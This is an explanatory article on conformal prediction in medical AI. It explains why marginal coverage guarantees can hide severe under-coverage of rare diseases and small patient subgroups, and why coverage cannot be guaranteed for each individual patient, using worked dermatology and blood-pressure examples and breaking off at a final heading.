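# Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal prediction: under-coverage of rare diseases and patient subgroups

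## How conformal prediction works and what its guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a stated error rate to the output of a predictive model. It returns a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, which contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, such as 90%. This probability is called the set's coverage. A user who wants 90% coverage sets the miscoverage level, written α, to 0.10. In medicine, the model might be a neural network that reads photographs of skin lesions, and the prediction set might be "mole" for one patient and "mole or melanoma" for the next.

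The 90% is an average over patients, though, so a hospital's prediction sets may reach 90% coverage overall and still leave out the true diagnosis far more than one time in ten for patients with a rare disease, in a particular age band or with a particular skin tone. Coverage below the target is called under-coverage. Whether it can be prevented, and for which patients, depends on how the sets are constructed.

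The method dates from the 1990s. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, modified the support vector machine, a type of classifier, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. That early version returned one label and one confidence figure. The present form returns a set of labels, and Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, gives this as one of two main reasons why it replaced the early version, because the guarantee for a set is easy to state as an upper limit on the probability of error.

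### Why a classifier's probabilities are not enough

A modern classifier gives every diagnosis a score. For one lesion, it might give 0.70 for mole and 0.30 for melanoma. These scores look like probabilities, but they usually come from a final step called softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs so that they sum to one. Nothing in that step ties the scores to how often each diagnosis is right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats softmax outputs as a heuristic for this reason. If the network has overfitted its training data, a score of 0.70 may mean very little.

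A model's probabilities are well calibrated if about 70% of the predictions to which it gave a probability of about 0.70 are correct, and the same holds at other levels. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by bin size. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* computes it alongside the more familiar measures because accuracy does not measure calibration. A model can separate malignant from benign tumours very well and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

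Medical models often do badly on this check. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, the ordinary softmax classifier favoured high-confidence predictions that tended to be wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and found every model overconfident on medical questions, including the larger ones. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a pilot audit of six such models on brain scans, found that the newest and most accurate model was also the most overconfident on the cases it got wrong. The audit used a small sample from one public data set, but its result is evidence against the hope that overconfidence will disappear as models improve. A clinician also can't correct the problem by slightly lowering every confidence figure, because some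 figures are already too low. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image classifiers, found underconfidence as well as overconfidence, with overconfidence more prominent in some models that read tissue slides.

Suppose a doctor wants a shortlist that contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time. If the model's probabilities were perfect, the doctor could start with the most likely diagnosis and keep adding the next most likely until the total passed 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this rule and note that it does not achieve the intended coverage in practice because the probabilities are inaccurate. Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities only to rank the diagnoses from most to least plausible. It sets the cut-off using labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

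The doctor gets a list whose error rate is known on average, and the list's length roughly indicates how difficult the case is. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows an image of colon tissue whose prediction set holds two labels, "normal colon mucosa" (correct) and "cancer-associated stroma". The top label alone would not have shown that the model had trouble telling these apart.

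### The procedure, step by step

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, in which the developer splits the labelled data into one part for training and another for setting the cut-off. It has four steps.

1. Train the model on the training part, then leave it alone.
2. Run the model on the other part, the calibration set of n cases, and give each case a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the case's true label. A high score means that the true label fitted badly in the model's terms.
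3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. (The half-brackets mean "round up".) This k-th smallest score is the threshold. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and every label enters every set.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of each possible label as though it were the true one, and put into the prediction set every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

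"Calibration" has a narrower meaning here than it did a few paragraphs ago. The steps only set a cut-off on the model's probabilities and don't correct them if they are wrong.

Suppose a skin clinic has a trained classifier and 99 lesions for calibration, 90 of them moles and 9 melanomas. It wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.10 and k = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90. The clinic scores all 99 lesions and uses the 90th smallest score, 0.80, as the threshold. A label's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

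Two new patients come in.

| New lesion | Label | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mole | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| A | melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| B | mole | 0.85 | 0.15 | yes |
| B | melanoma | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |

Lesion A gets both labels and lesion B gets only "mole". A dermatologist might reasonably object to excluding melanoma at 0.15, because the procedure doesn't account for how much worse a missed melanoma is than an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold depends only on α and the calibration scores. The clinic also used pooled calibration, which sorts all 99 scores in one list regardless of which came from the nine melanomas.

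The same sets can be constructed using p-values, as in hypothesis testing. A candidate label's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus 1, divided by n + 1. The label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds α. The calculations below assume that no two scores are equal. At most nine of the 99 calibration lesions score 0.85 or higher, so melanoma's p-value for lesion B is at most 10/100. This does not exceed 0.10, so melanoma is excluded. For lesion A, at least ten calibration lesions score above 0.70, so melanoma's p-value is at least 11/100 and it stays in the set.

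The same four steps work when the answer is a number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10–15 mmHg. The score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual fall, and the prediction set is the interval from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold. Every patient gets an interval of the same width, which is crude if some patients are much harder to predict than others. One remedy is to divide each difference by an estimate of how much the fall varies among similar patients.

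Developers can choose almost any score. The simple score in the lesion example gives the smallest sets on average, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, but it tends to under-cover hard subgroups and over-cover easy ones. They describe an alternative that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, which takes all of the model's output into account rather than the probability of a single label.

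### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is a counting argument. Its one substantial assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. So are patients picked at random without replacement from a finite register, even though those draws are not independent. In the clinic example, if someone received the files of the 99 calibration lesions and the new lesion, shuffled and with the dates removed, they could do no better than guess which file was new.

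The new lesion also has a score for its true label, although the clinic doesn't know that label yet. The clinic fixed its model before using any of these 100 lesions, so the same formula gives all 100 scores. Because the lesions are exchangeable, their scores are too. If there are no ties, the new lesion's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from smallest to largest.

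The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when this score is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. (If it is the 90th smallest, 89 calibration scores lie below it, so the 90th smallest calibration score lies above it.) Each rank has probability 1/100, so the coverage is 90%.

For any n and α, as long as k is no larger than n, the same count gives

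coverage = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that rounding up can raise coverage by at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, it adds nothing. Ties among the scores can only raise coverage further, so the lower bound still holds.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new patient as one of the group, along with the calibration cases. With ten calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, the formula gives k = ⌈11 × 0.90⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest score. A new case falls at or below it with probability 10/11, about 91%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the ninth smallest score. Nine of the ten calibration cases fall at or below that score, but a new case does so with probability 9/11, about 82%.

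The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.50 to mole and 0.50 to melanoma for every lesion. All the calibration scores are 0.50, so the threshold is 0.50 and every patient gets both labels. Coverage is 100%, but the sets do not help distinguish a mole from a melanoma. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with scores that are pure noise, which produce sets of randomly selected labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. Good coverage is therefore not evidence of a good model, but a better model produces smaller sets.

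The argument requires that the calibration cases not be used to train or choose the model. If the clinic had trained its classifier on the same 99 lesions, the network would probably have fitted them too well, so their scores would be lower than a new lesion's and the threshold would be too low. Subtler leaks also break the guarantee. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a developer with two finished models keeps whichever has the lower error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from those same cases.

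Full conformal prediction, an older variant that needs more computation, does not split the data. It adds the new patient to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the model each time, so that the procedure uses old and new cases in the same way. This is rarely practical for large neural networks.

### What the guarantee averages over

Write X for the new patient's features (here, the photograph), Y for the true label, D for the calibration set, and C(X; D) for the prediction set that the procedure builds from them. The guarantee of marginal coverage is

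P( Y ∈ C(X; D) ) ≥ 1 − α,

and everything turns on what the P ranges over. Kladny and colleagues write all three of X, Y and D beside it as subscripts, a useful habit, because each of them is random and the 90% is an average over each.

The 90% coverage is an average over patients, labels and calibration batches, with the model held fixed. Patients count in the proportions in which they turn up, so if nine lesions in ten are moles, moles make up nine tenths of the average. The average includes labels because a benign and a malignant lesion can look the same in a photograph, and a prediction set that contains the true label for one may not contain it for the other. It includes calibration batches because a different batch of 99 lesions would have given the clinic a different threshold, perhaps 0.74 or 0.86. The clinic collects only one of the batches it might have collected and keeps one threshold,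 so with few calibration cases its actual coverage can be far from 90%.

Lesion B received the set "mole". The 90% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, averaged over all possible patients and calibration sets, so it does not support telling this patient that there is a 90% chance the lesion is a mole. Barber and colleagues draw the same distinction for the doctor who forecasts blood pressure. At a 95% target, the doctor's statements are right 95% of the time on average over everyone who might come to the clinic, but this does not mean they are right with 95% probability for a particular patient.

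Stronger guarantees hold one of the random quantities fixed and require the target level within what remains. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, sorted them into a scheme that later work still follows. To motivate it he imagines a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and for no women, a result with which neither sex has much reason to be satisfied. His scheme has three conditions:

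- Calibration-conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X; D) | D), holds the calibration data fixed, and it is the coverage that a clinic with one threshold actually delivers to its future patients.
- Individual-conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X; D) | X = x), holds the patient's features fixed, so that the target must be met among patients with exactly this photograph or exactly this record.
- Class-conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X; D) | Y = y), holds the true label fixed, so that at α = 0.10 the sets must contain "melanoma" for 90% of the patients who have a melanoma.

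One can impose any combination of these three conditions, including none, which gives eight notions of validity. Vovk draws them as the corners of a cube, with marginal coverage at one corner and coverage conditional on all three at the opposite corner.

Group-conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X; D) | G = g), is also useful in medicine. It conditions only on the patient's group G, such as an age band or a skin tone. This is a coarser version of conditioning on features, because all patients between 60 and 70 are counted together, however different their photographs. Vovk's framework allows this because users can divide cases into categories by features, by label or by both.

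Split conformal prediction comes close to calibration-conditional coverage without modification if the calibration set is large enough. Class-conditional and group-conditional coverage require modifying the procedure to use a separate threshold for each class or group. No method can guarantee individual-conditional coverage in a useful form without assuming much more about the data than exchangeability.

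## How a correct average can hide a group that is failed

Sort a clinic's patients into groups by diagnosis, age, skin tone or anything else, so that each patient belongs to exactly one group. Marginal coverage is then the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by size:

marginal coverage = π₁c₁ + π₂c₂ + … ,

where π is a group's share of the patients and c is its coverage. The marginal guarantee puts a lower limit on the total and none on the separate terms, and many different combinations of terms give the same total.

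Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an example from dermatology. Suppose that 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black, and that the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.874 + 0.031 = 0.905.

In this hypothetical example, the clinic meets its 90% target, but its prediction sets leave out the true diagnosis for 38% of black patients. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern across diagnoses in a real test on images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was above the target for moles, which are common, and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

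The same arithmetic applies to Vovk's example, in which the error rate is 10% for men and 0% for women. If half the patients are men, the overall error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%, which is the nominal rate.

In the dermatology example, coverage for white patients is only 1.5 points above the overall figure, and coverage for black patients is 28.5 points below it. The second gap is 19 times the first because there are 19 white patients for every black patient. With two groups, this always holds:

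shortfall of the smaller group = surplus of the larger group × (larger share / smaller share),

with both gaps measured from overall coverage. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, use this relation to explain results from drug screening, where models predict the properties of chemical compounds. One of their data sets records whether a compound crosses from the blood into the brain, and about 3.3 compounds do so for each one that doesn't. At a 90% target, overall coverage was 90.2%. It was 98.1% for the common class and 64.8% for the rare one.

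One can calculate the worst case before training a model. The relation can't quite predict the actual size of the failure at that point, although they present it as a way to do so, because the larger group's surplus is unknown until someone has measured coverage separately for each group.

### The worst case for a group of a given size

The larger group's surplus has a limit, since no group's coverage can exceed 100%. Take a group with population share π and coverage c, and let r be the coverage of everyone else. By the law of total probability,

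1 − α ≤ πc + (1 − π)r ≤ πc + (1 − π).

The first inequality is the marginal guarantee, and the second holds because r is at most 1. Rearranging gives c ≥ 1 − α/π. Coverage can't be negative either, so the marginal guarantee ensures that the group has coverage of at least

max(0, 1 − α/π).

Counting errors gives the same result. At α = 0.10, the sets may miss the true answer for 100 patients in every 1,000, and the guarantee allows all 100 to come from one group. If that group has 228 of the 1,000 patients, the sets contain the true answer for the other 128, or 56.1% of the group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived this limit in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* for a lung cancer cohort in which 22.8% of patients, or 228 in every 1,000, died within two years.

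| Group's share of patients (π) | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.228 | 0.561 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 |

The prediction sets may therefore miss the true label for every member of a group whose share is no larger than α. In the dermatology example, the sets could leave out the true diagnosis for every black patient and contain it for every white patient, and overall coverage would still be 95%, above the target. The men in Vovk's example are also a worst case, because with α = 0.05 and π = 0.50 the lower limit on their coverage is 90%, which is exactly what they get.

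*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. A doctor uses a system that reads head CT scans, and its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. The doctor then notices that the sets list only common, fairly harmless conditions, such as concussion, and never a bleed inside the skull. The 90% guarantee can still hold as long as the conditions that never appear account for no more than 10% of patients.

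Lowering α raises the minimum coverage guaranteed to a group, but it usually makes the lists longer for everybody. A clinic that relied on the marginal guarantee alone would need α/π = 0.10 to guarantee 90% coverage for a group that makes up 5% of patients (π = 0.05). That requires α = 0.005, a 99.5% coverage target for all patients. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, the target would have to be 99.99%.

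Real coverage can come close to the worst case. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested the same type of model on four drug data sets, with a 90% coverage target. The table shows the worst case, which follows from the rare class's share, and the last column shows the coverage they measured.

| Property predicted | Rare class's share | Worst case | Measured coverage of rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
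| Blocks an enzyme (beta-secretase 1) | 46% | 78% | 89.4% |
| Crosses into the brain | 23% | 57% | 64.8% |
| Triggers a cellular stress response | 16% | 38% | 38.9% |
| Failed clinical trials because of toxicity | 8% | 0% | 4.2% |

In the stress-response data, coverage of the rare class is within a percentage point of its worst case, so almost every error fell in that class. In the enzyme data, coverage of the rare class is close to the target and far above its worst case. The worst case depends only on a group's size, so something else must determine how close the group's coverage comes to it.

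### Why the shortfall goes to particular groups

The skin clinic's pooled threshold of 0.80 was the 90th smallest of its 99 calibration scores, so nine lesions score above it. Suppose three of them are moles and six are melanomas.

| | Moles | Melanomas | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration lesions | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| True label scores 0.80 or less | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Coverage | 97% | 33% | 91% |

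These are shares of the calibration lesions, and with only nine melanomas, the 33% is a rough estimate for future patients. The gap arises because the model gave "melanoma" a probability below 0.20 for six of the nine melanomas. If the nine highest scores had all belonged to melanomas, the clinic could have had the same threshold and guarantee with a melanoma coverage of zero.

If F(t) is the share of a group's cases whose true label scores t or less, the group's coverage under a pooled threshold q is F(q). The group's own (1 − α) quantile is the threshold that would give it exactly 1 − α coverage, or 90% at α = 0.10. The group falls short exactly when this quantile is above the pooled threshold. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in an audit of Alzheimer's forecasts. The size of the shortfall is the share of the group's cases that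 score between the pooled threshold and the group's quantile. If the melanomas' quantile were 0.95, for instance, the shortfall would be the share of melanomas that score between 0.80 and 0.95.

The pooled threshold lies between the lowest and highest of the groups' quantiles, and a group that supplies most of the calibration cases pulls it towards its own quantile. Unless all the groups have the same quantile, coverage will be above the target in some groups and below it in others. In the brain-penetration data, the common class's scores cluster near zero, while the rare class's scores spread to high values.

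Accurate probabilities don't remove this problem. Lesion B got the set "mole" because the model gave mole a probability of 0.85 and melanoma 0.15. If these probabilities were exactly right, 15 of every 100 lesions that look like B would be melanomas, and all 15 patients would get a set without melanoma. When a rare disease resembles a common one, the correct probability for the rare disease is low, so its score is high.

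The drug-screening results are consistent with this. The classifiers that Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov checked had expected calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.10, but coverage of the rare class still fell far short of the target. They argue that temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, would not help. This method divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. With two possible labels, the scores stay in the same order, so the same labels fall below the new threshold and every prediction set stays the same.

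### What raises a group's scores

A model usually fits a group less well when it is trained on few examples from that group. In *With Malice Towards None* (2019), Romano, Barber and colleagues note that a larger group can dominate the fit and make it worse for smaller ones. In their genetics example, two databases widely used by clinicians over-represent European variants because most studies recruited Europeans. Disease risks calculated from them would be more accurate for people of European descent than for others.

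Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, studied photographs of mouth lesions, of which 748 were benign, 1,393 were disorders that may become malignant and only 129 were cancers. At an 80% target, overall coverage was 84.0%, but coverage of cancer was 44.1%. They then added 750 synthetic cancer images to the training data, and coverage of cancer rose to 76.2%.

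The two cancer figures come from different test sets, with 34 cancers in the first and 84 in the second. The extra 50 were training images when the synthetic images were generated, and some may have served as templates for them, which would make the second figure too high. A rise in cancer coverage is still plausible, but coverage of benign lesions fell from 83.8% to 67.2%, so much of the under-coverage shifted from cancers to benign lesions.

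Some cases are harder whatever the training data. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has roughly similar numbers of images for each of its 1,000 classes, so rarity can't explain large differences in coverage between them. When Ding and colleagues ran the standard procedure on it with a 90% target, coverage was 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) grouped images by difficulty, measured by where the classifier ranked the true label. Coverage was 95% when the true label came first and 78% when it came second or third, even though the sets in the harder cases averaged 15.7 labels, against 5.2. This grouping can't be used in advance because it requires knowing the true label.

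Classes that resemble one another are probably harder to cover. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, measured how close each ImageNet class lies to its neighbours in the classifier's final layer. They used this and a few other features to predict which classes needed a higher threshold. Their corrections raised the lowest coverage among classes with no calibration data by 5.8 percentage points, without increasing the average set size. However, they had to shrink the predicted corrections to about a tenth of their original size before these did more good than harm, so the features predict the threshold a class needs rather weakly.

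Labels can also be the problem. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong, or is one of several that experts would defend, a good model may give it a low probability, and the case then gets a high score. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed, and weighted each possible condition by expert opinion. Prediction sets calibrated on the top-voted condition captured only 62% of that weight on average. A patient group whose conditions are disputed more often would tend to have higher scores for this reason alone.

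When a model predicts a number, a group can have large errors, and so high scores, simply because its outcomes vary more. In the earlier example of a doctor forecasting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, suppose the forecast is right on average for every patient, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for nine patients in ten and 10 mmHg for the tenth. The pooled threshold for 90% coverage is about 9 mmHg, which gives about 93% coverage for the predictable patients and 63% for the variable ones. The variable patients would need an interval of about 16 mmHg either side of the forecast to reach 90%. The model has no bias against them, and there may be no way to improve its forecasts for them.

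### Why more calibration data does not help

Calibrating on more lesions with the same mix would not fix the under-coverage of melanomas. Suppose the clinic collects 9,900 lesions instead of 99, and the first batch was typical. The threshold is again near 0.80, and about 600 of the 900 melanomas score above it. The larger calibration set gives a more precise estimate of the pooled threshold, but that threshold is too low for melanomas.

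*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) shows that the gap between a subgroup's measured coverage and the target depends partly on how far the subgroup's score distribution differs from the pooled one, and partly on chance in the calibration and test samples. Larger samples reduce only the part due to chance.

More calibration data can slightly lower coverage for a group that is already under-covered. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged their pooled calibration set, coverage for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's fell from 88.9% to 86.2%, against a 90% target. The smaller set had partly hidden the shortfall because its intervals were about a tenth wider.

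Additional training data can change the model and therefore the scores. This is why the synthetic images could raise coverage of mouth cancer, whereas extra calibration images of the same mix would not have.

### Rare groups that are easy to predict

The quantile condition implies that rarity alone does not cause under-coverage, even though coverage in the four drug data sets gets steadily worse as the rare class gets rarer. Suppose the skin clinic also sees a very rare type of lesion that looks like no other, and the model always gives the correct diagnosis a probability above 0.90. The scores for these lesions are all below 0.10, far under the pooled threshold of 0.80, so the threshold over-covers this group, at 100%, however few patients belong to it.

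Some small groups in real data also have coverage above the target. Non-white participants were a small minority in one of the Alzheimer's cohorts, yet their coverage was 95.1% at a 90% target. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, found small groups on both sides of the target when they predicted the answers of 4,591 Americans to a survey question. Coverage averaged 86.7% for a group of 151 respondents and 92.3% for a group of 144. Some of these differences may be due to chance because the groups are so small, but they don't support the idea that a small group must be under-covered.

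The drug data sets differ in chemistry as well as class balance, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rarity. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov name a second requirement, that the model must handle the common class better than the rare one. Rarity often contributes to this, because the model has few training examples of a rare disease and gives it a low probability when it resembles a common one.

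Whether a rare class gets lower coverage than a more common one can depend on the model. Ghosh and colleagues tested skin lesions at an 80% target. The rarest class was squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with 793 images, while benign keratosis, a harmless growth, had 3,284. When one pretrained network supplied the image features, coverage was 77.0% for the cancer and 68.0% for the keratosis, but with another network it was 50.0% and 65.1%.

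## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual patient

A patient belongs to many groups at once, and good coverage for patients in her age band doesn't ensure good coverage for those with her skin tone or diagnosis. A separate guarantee for each patient, called individual-conditional coverage, would avoid this problem. It requires coverage of at least 1 − α among patients with exactly the features x, for every possible x.

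Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor who forecasts blood pressure could meet a 95% marginal target and still be wrong about every patient under 25. The bound 1 − α/π allows this if under-25s make up no more than 5% of patients. Individual-conditional coverage would rule it out, because the forecast for a 24-year-old would have to be right with 95% probability given that patient's own age, family history and symptoms.

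Choosing the smallest region that meets the marginal target can also leave unusual patients without coverage. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with one feature that carries no information about the outcome. Suppose the feature is a blood test result, and both it and the outcome follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sensible 90% interval for the outcome is −1.64 to 1.64, whatever the test result. However, the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs of test result and outcome is a disc of radius 2.15. A patient with a test result of 0 would get the interval −2.15 to 2.15, which has 97% coverage. The interval shrinks as the result moves away from 0, and the 3% of patients with results beyond 2.15 in either direction get an empty set.

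In image classification, individual-conditional coverage is harder to interpret as a goal when the image fully determines the diagnosis, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. All patients with identical photographs then have the same diagnosis. Once the clinic has computed its threshold, the prediction set contains that diagnosis for all of them or for none, so coverage is either 100% or 0%.

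### The impossibility result

Vovk, as well as Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee individual-conditional coverage and still give useful prediction sets if the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of patients and outcomes. The result applies to patients whose exact features have zero probability of occurring again, as is usual when a feature is a continuous measurement.

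If the model predicts a number, the expected length of such a patient's interval is infinite. If the model chooses among labels, the patient's prediction set includes each label, plausible or not, with probability at least 1 − α, so the expected size of the set is at least (1 − α) times the number of labels. At α = 0.10, this minimum is 1.8 labels for a classifier that distinguishes moles from melanomas, and about 103 labels for one that distinguishes 114 skin conditions.

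A clinic could produce sets of the same sizes without looking at the patient, by using a random number generator to list every diagnosis with probability 90% and none with probability 10%. These sets meet the 90% target for each individual but are useless. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that no method with the individual guarantee can produce smaller sets on average for such a patient.

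### Why the data cannot rule out an exception

The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one that is indistinguishable from it in the data. The version below uses Vovk's imaginary population as simplified by Tibshirani and colleagues, who change the population at a single point. Suppose a clinic has a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual, and a new patient arrives with photograph x₀.

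1. The calibration set has zero probability of containing exactly this photograph. Even two photographs of the same lesion differ in some pixels.
2. Imagine a second population that matches the real one except that every patient with exactly photograph x₀ has a melanoma. The guarantee assumes nothing about the population, so it must hold here too.
3. In the second population, the prediction set for x₀ must therefore contain "melanoma" with probability at least 90%.
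4. Calibration sets from the two populations have the same distribution, because the populations differ only at a photograph that the calibration sets don't contain. The method therefore produces the same prediction sets with the same probabilities in both.
5. In the real population, then, the set for x₀ also contains "melanoma" with probability at least 90%, however harmless the lesion looks.

The same steps work for "mole" or any other label, and adding up the probabilities gives the minimum expected size of the set. For a numerical outcome, the second population spreads the outcomes of patients with features x₀ evenly over a range. The interval must then cover at least 90% of that range on average. Since the range can be arbitrarily large, the interval's expected length must be infinite.

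Vovk's guarantee allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, so changing the outcome for a single photograph would prove nothing. His proof instead changes the outcomes for a small set of photographs, rare enough that the calibration data will almost certainly miss it. If the set has a probability of one in a million, a calibration sample of 1,000 patients has about a 0.1% chance of including anyone from it.

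The result doesn't depend on the size of the calibration set, so collecting data from more patients can't overcome it. A better model can't either, because the guarantee must hold even in populations where the model is wrong about x₀.

The first step fails if exact features recur. Vovk points out that a clinic can then calibrate using only earlier patients with the same features as the new one, and produce narrow predictions if it has enough of them. A model that receives only a patient's sex and ten-year age band has about twenty possible inputs, so the clinic could compute a threshold for each. But this is group-conditional coverage, because the model treats all women in their sixties as the same patient.

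### What assumptions can achieve

The proof uses an imaginary population in which the photograph x₀ shows a melanoma but all nearly identical photographs show moles. A doctor might reasonably object that this never happens, and the proof does fail if we exclude such populations. However, the guarantee then depends on an assumption that the calibration data can't fully confirm, since they look the same whether or not there is an exception at x₀.

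Coverage can be guaranteed for each patient under strong enough assumptions. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of the patient's features x plus normally distributed noise, with the same spread for everyone. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the standard prediction interval from linear regression then has exactly 1 − α coverage at every x, even with a limited sample. If the noise varies more for some patients than for others, the guarantee no longer holds.

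Lei and Wasserman make weaker assumptions, mainly that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually as the features change. They divide the range of the features into small bins and calibrate separately in each. Coverage within each bin holds without the smoothness assumptions, and with them, coverage at each individual x also approaches the target as the number of cases grows and the bins shrink. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, one feature and ten bins, the binned intervals had about the target coverage across the feature's range. Intervals with only the marginal guarantee were smaller overall, but they over-covered low values of the feature and under-covered high ones.

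This individual guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. It doesn't tell a clinic what coverage a particular patient has with the data collected so far. The approach can also be very slow. Under the simplest version of the assumptions, with d features and n cases, the difference between the constructed interval and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to

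(log n / n)^(1/(d + 3)).

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the difference takes 16 times as many cases with one feature and 8,192 times as many with ten. Lei and Wasserman prove that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. They also say their intervals are unsuitable for problems with many features, and a photograph has thousands of them.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

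Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker goal is possible, namely coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a chosen share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, coverage must be at least 95% in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. Any set of feature values counts as a group, even if nobody named it in advance.

Running the ordinary method at miscoverage level αδ instead of α achieves this, by the same bound as before. In the example, αδ = 0.005, so the marginal target rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the sets miss the true answer for at most 5 patients in 1,000.

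Raising the coverage target to protect small groups widens the intervals for every patient. Suppose the errors in the blood-pressure forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. A 95% interval extends 9.8 mmHg on either side of the forecast, and a 99.5% interval extends 14.0 mmHg. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients requires a 99.95% target, which extends the interval to 17.4 mmHg on either side. The increase would be larger if extreme errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

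Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no better method exists. To see why, suppose a method misses more than 5 of 1,000 patients, with no variation between calibration sets. If it misses 100 or fewer, we can add other patients to those it missed to form a group of 100, which is 10% of the total. If it misses more than 100, we can choose any 100 of them as the group. In both cases, the method misses more than 5% of the group.

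This argument has a gap, because the group depends on the patients' outcomes, whereas the guarantee covers only groups defined by features. The proof closes the gap by again using the fact that exact features don't recur. A very long list of patients drawn from the population can be treated as a population of its own. No two patients on the list have the same features, so any selection of them, including those the method tends to miss, is a group defined by features. If the list is long enough, a sample from it is almost indistinguishable from a sample from the original population. A method that works for every population must meet its guarantee for these groups as well.

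The word "essentially" allows for methods that deliberately give some patients an empty set. The exact result is that the expected length of the interval is at least

the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that could achieve marginal coverage p if the distribution were known. Setting c = 1 gives the αδ method. Smaller values of c correspond to giving randomly chosen patients an empty set and everyone else a wider interval. This doesn't help in the blood-pressure example, where c = 1 gives the shortest average length.

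### Choosing the groups in advance

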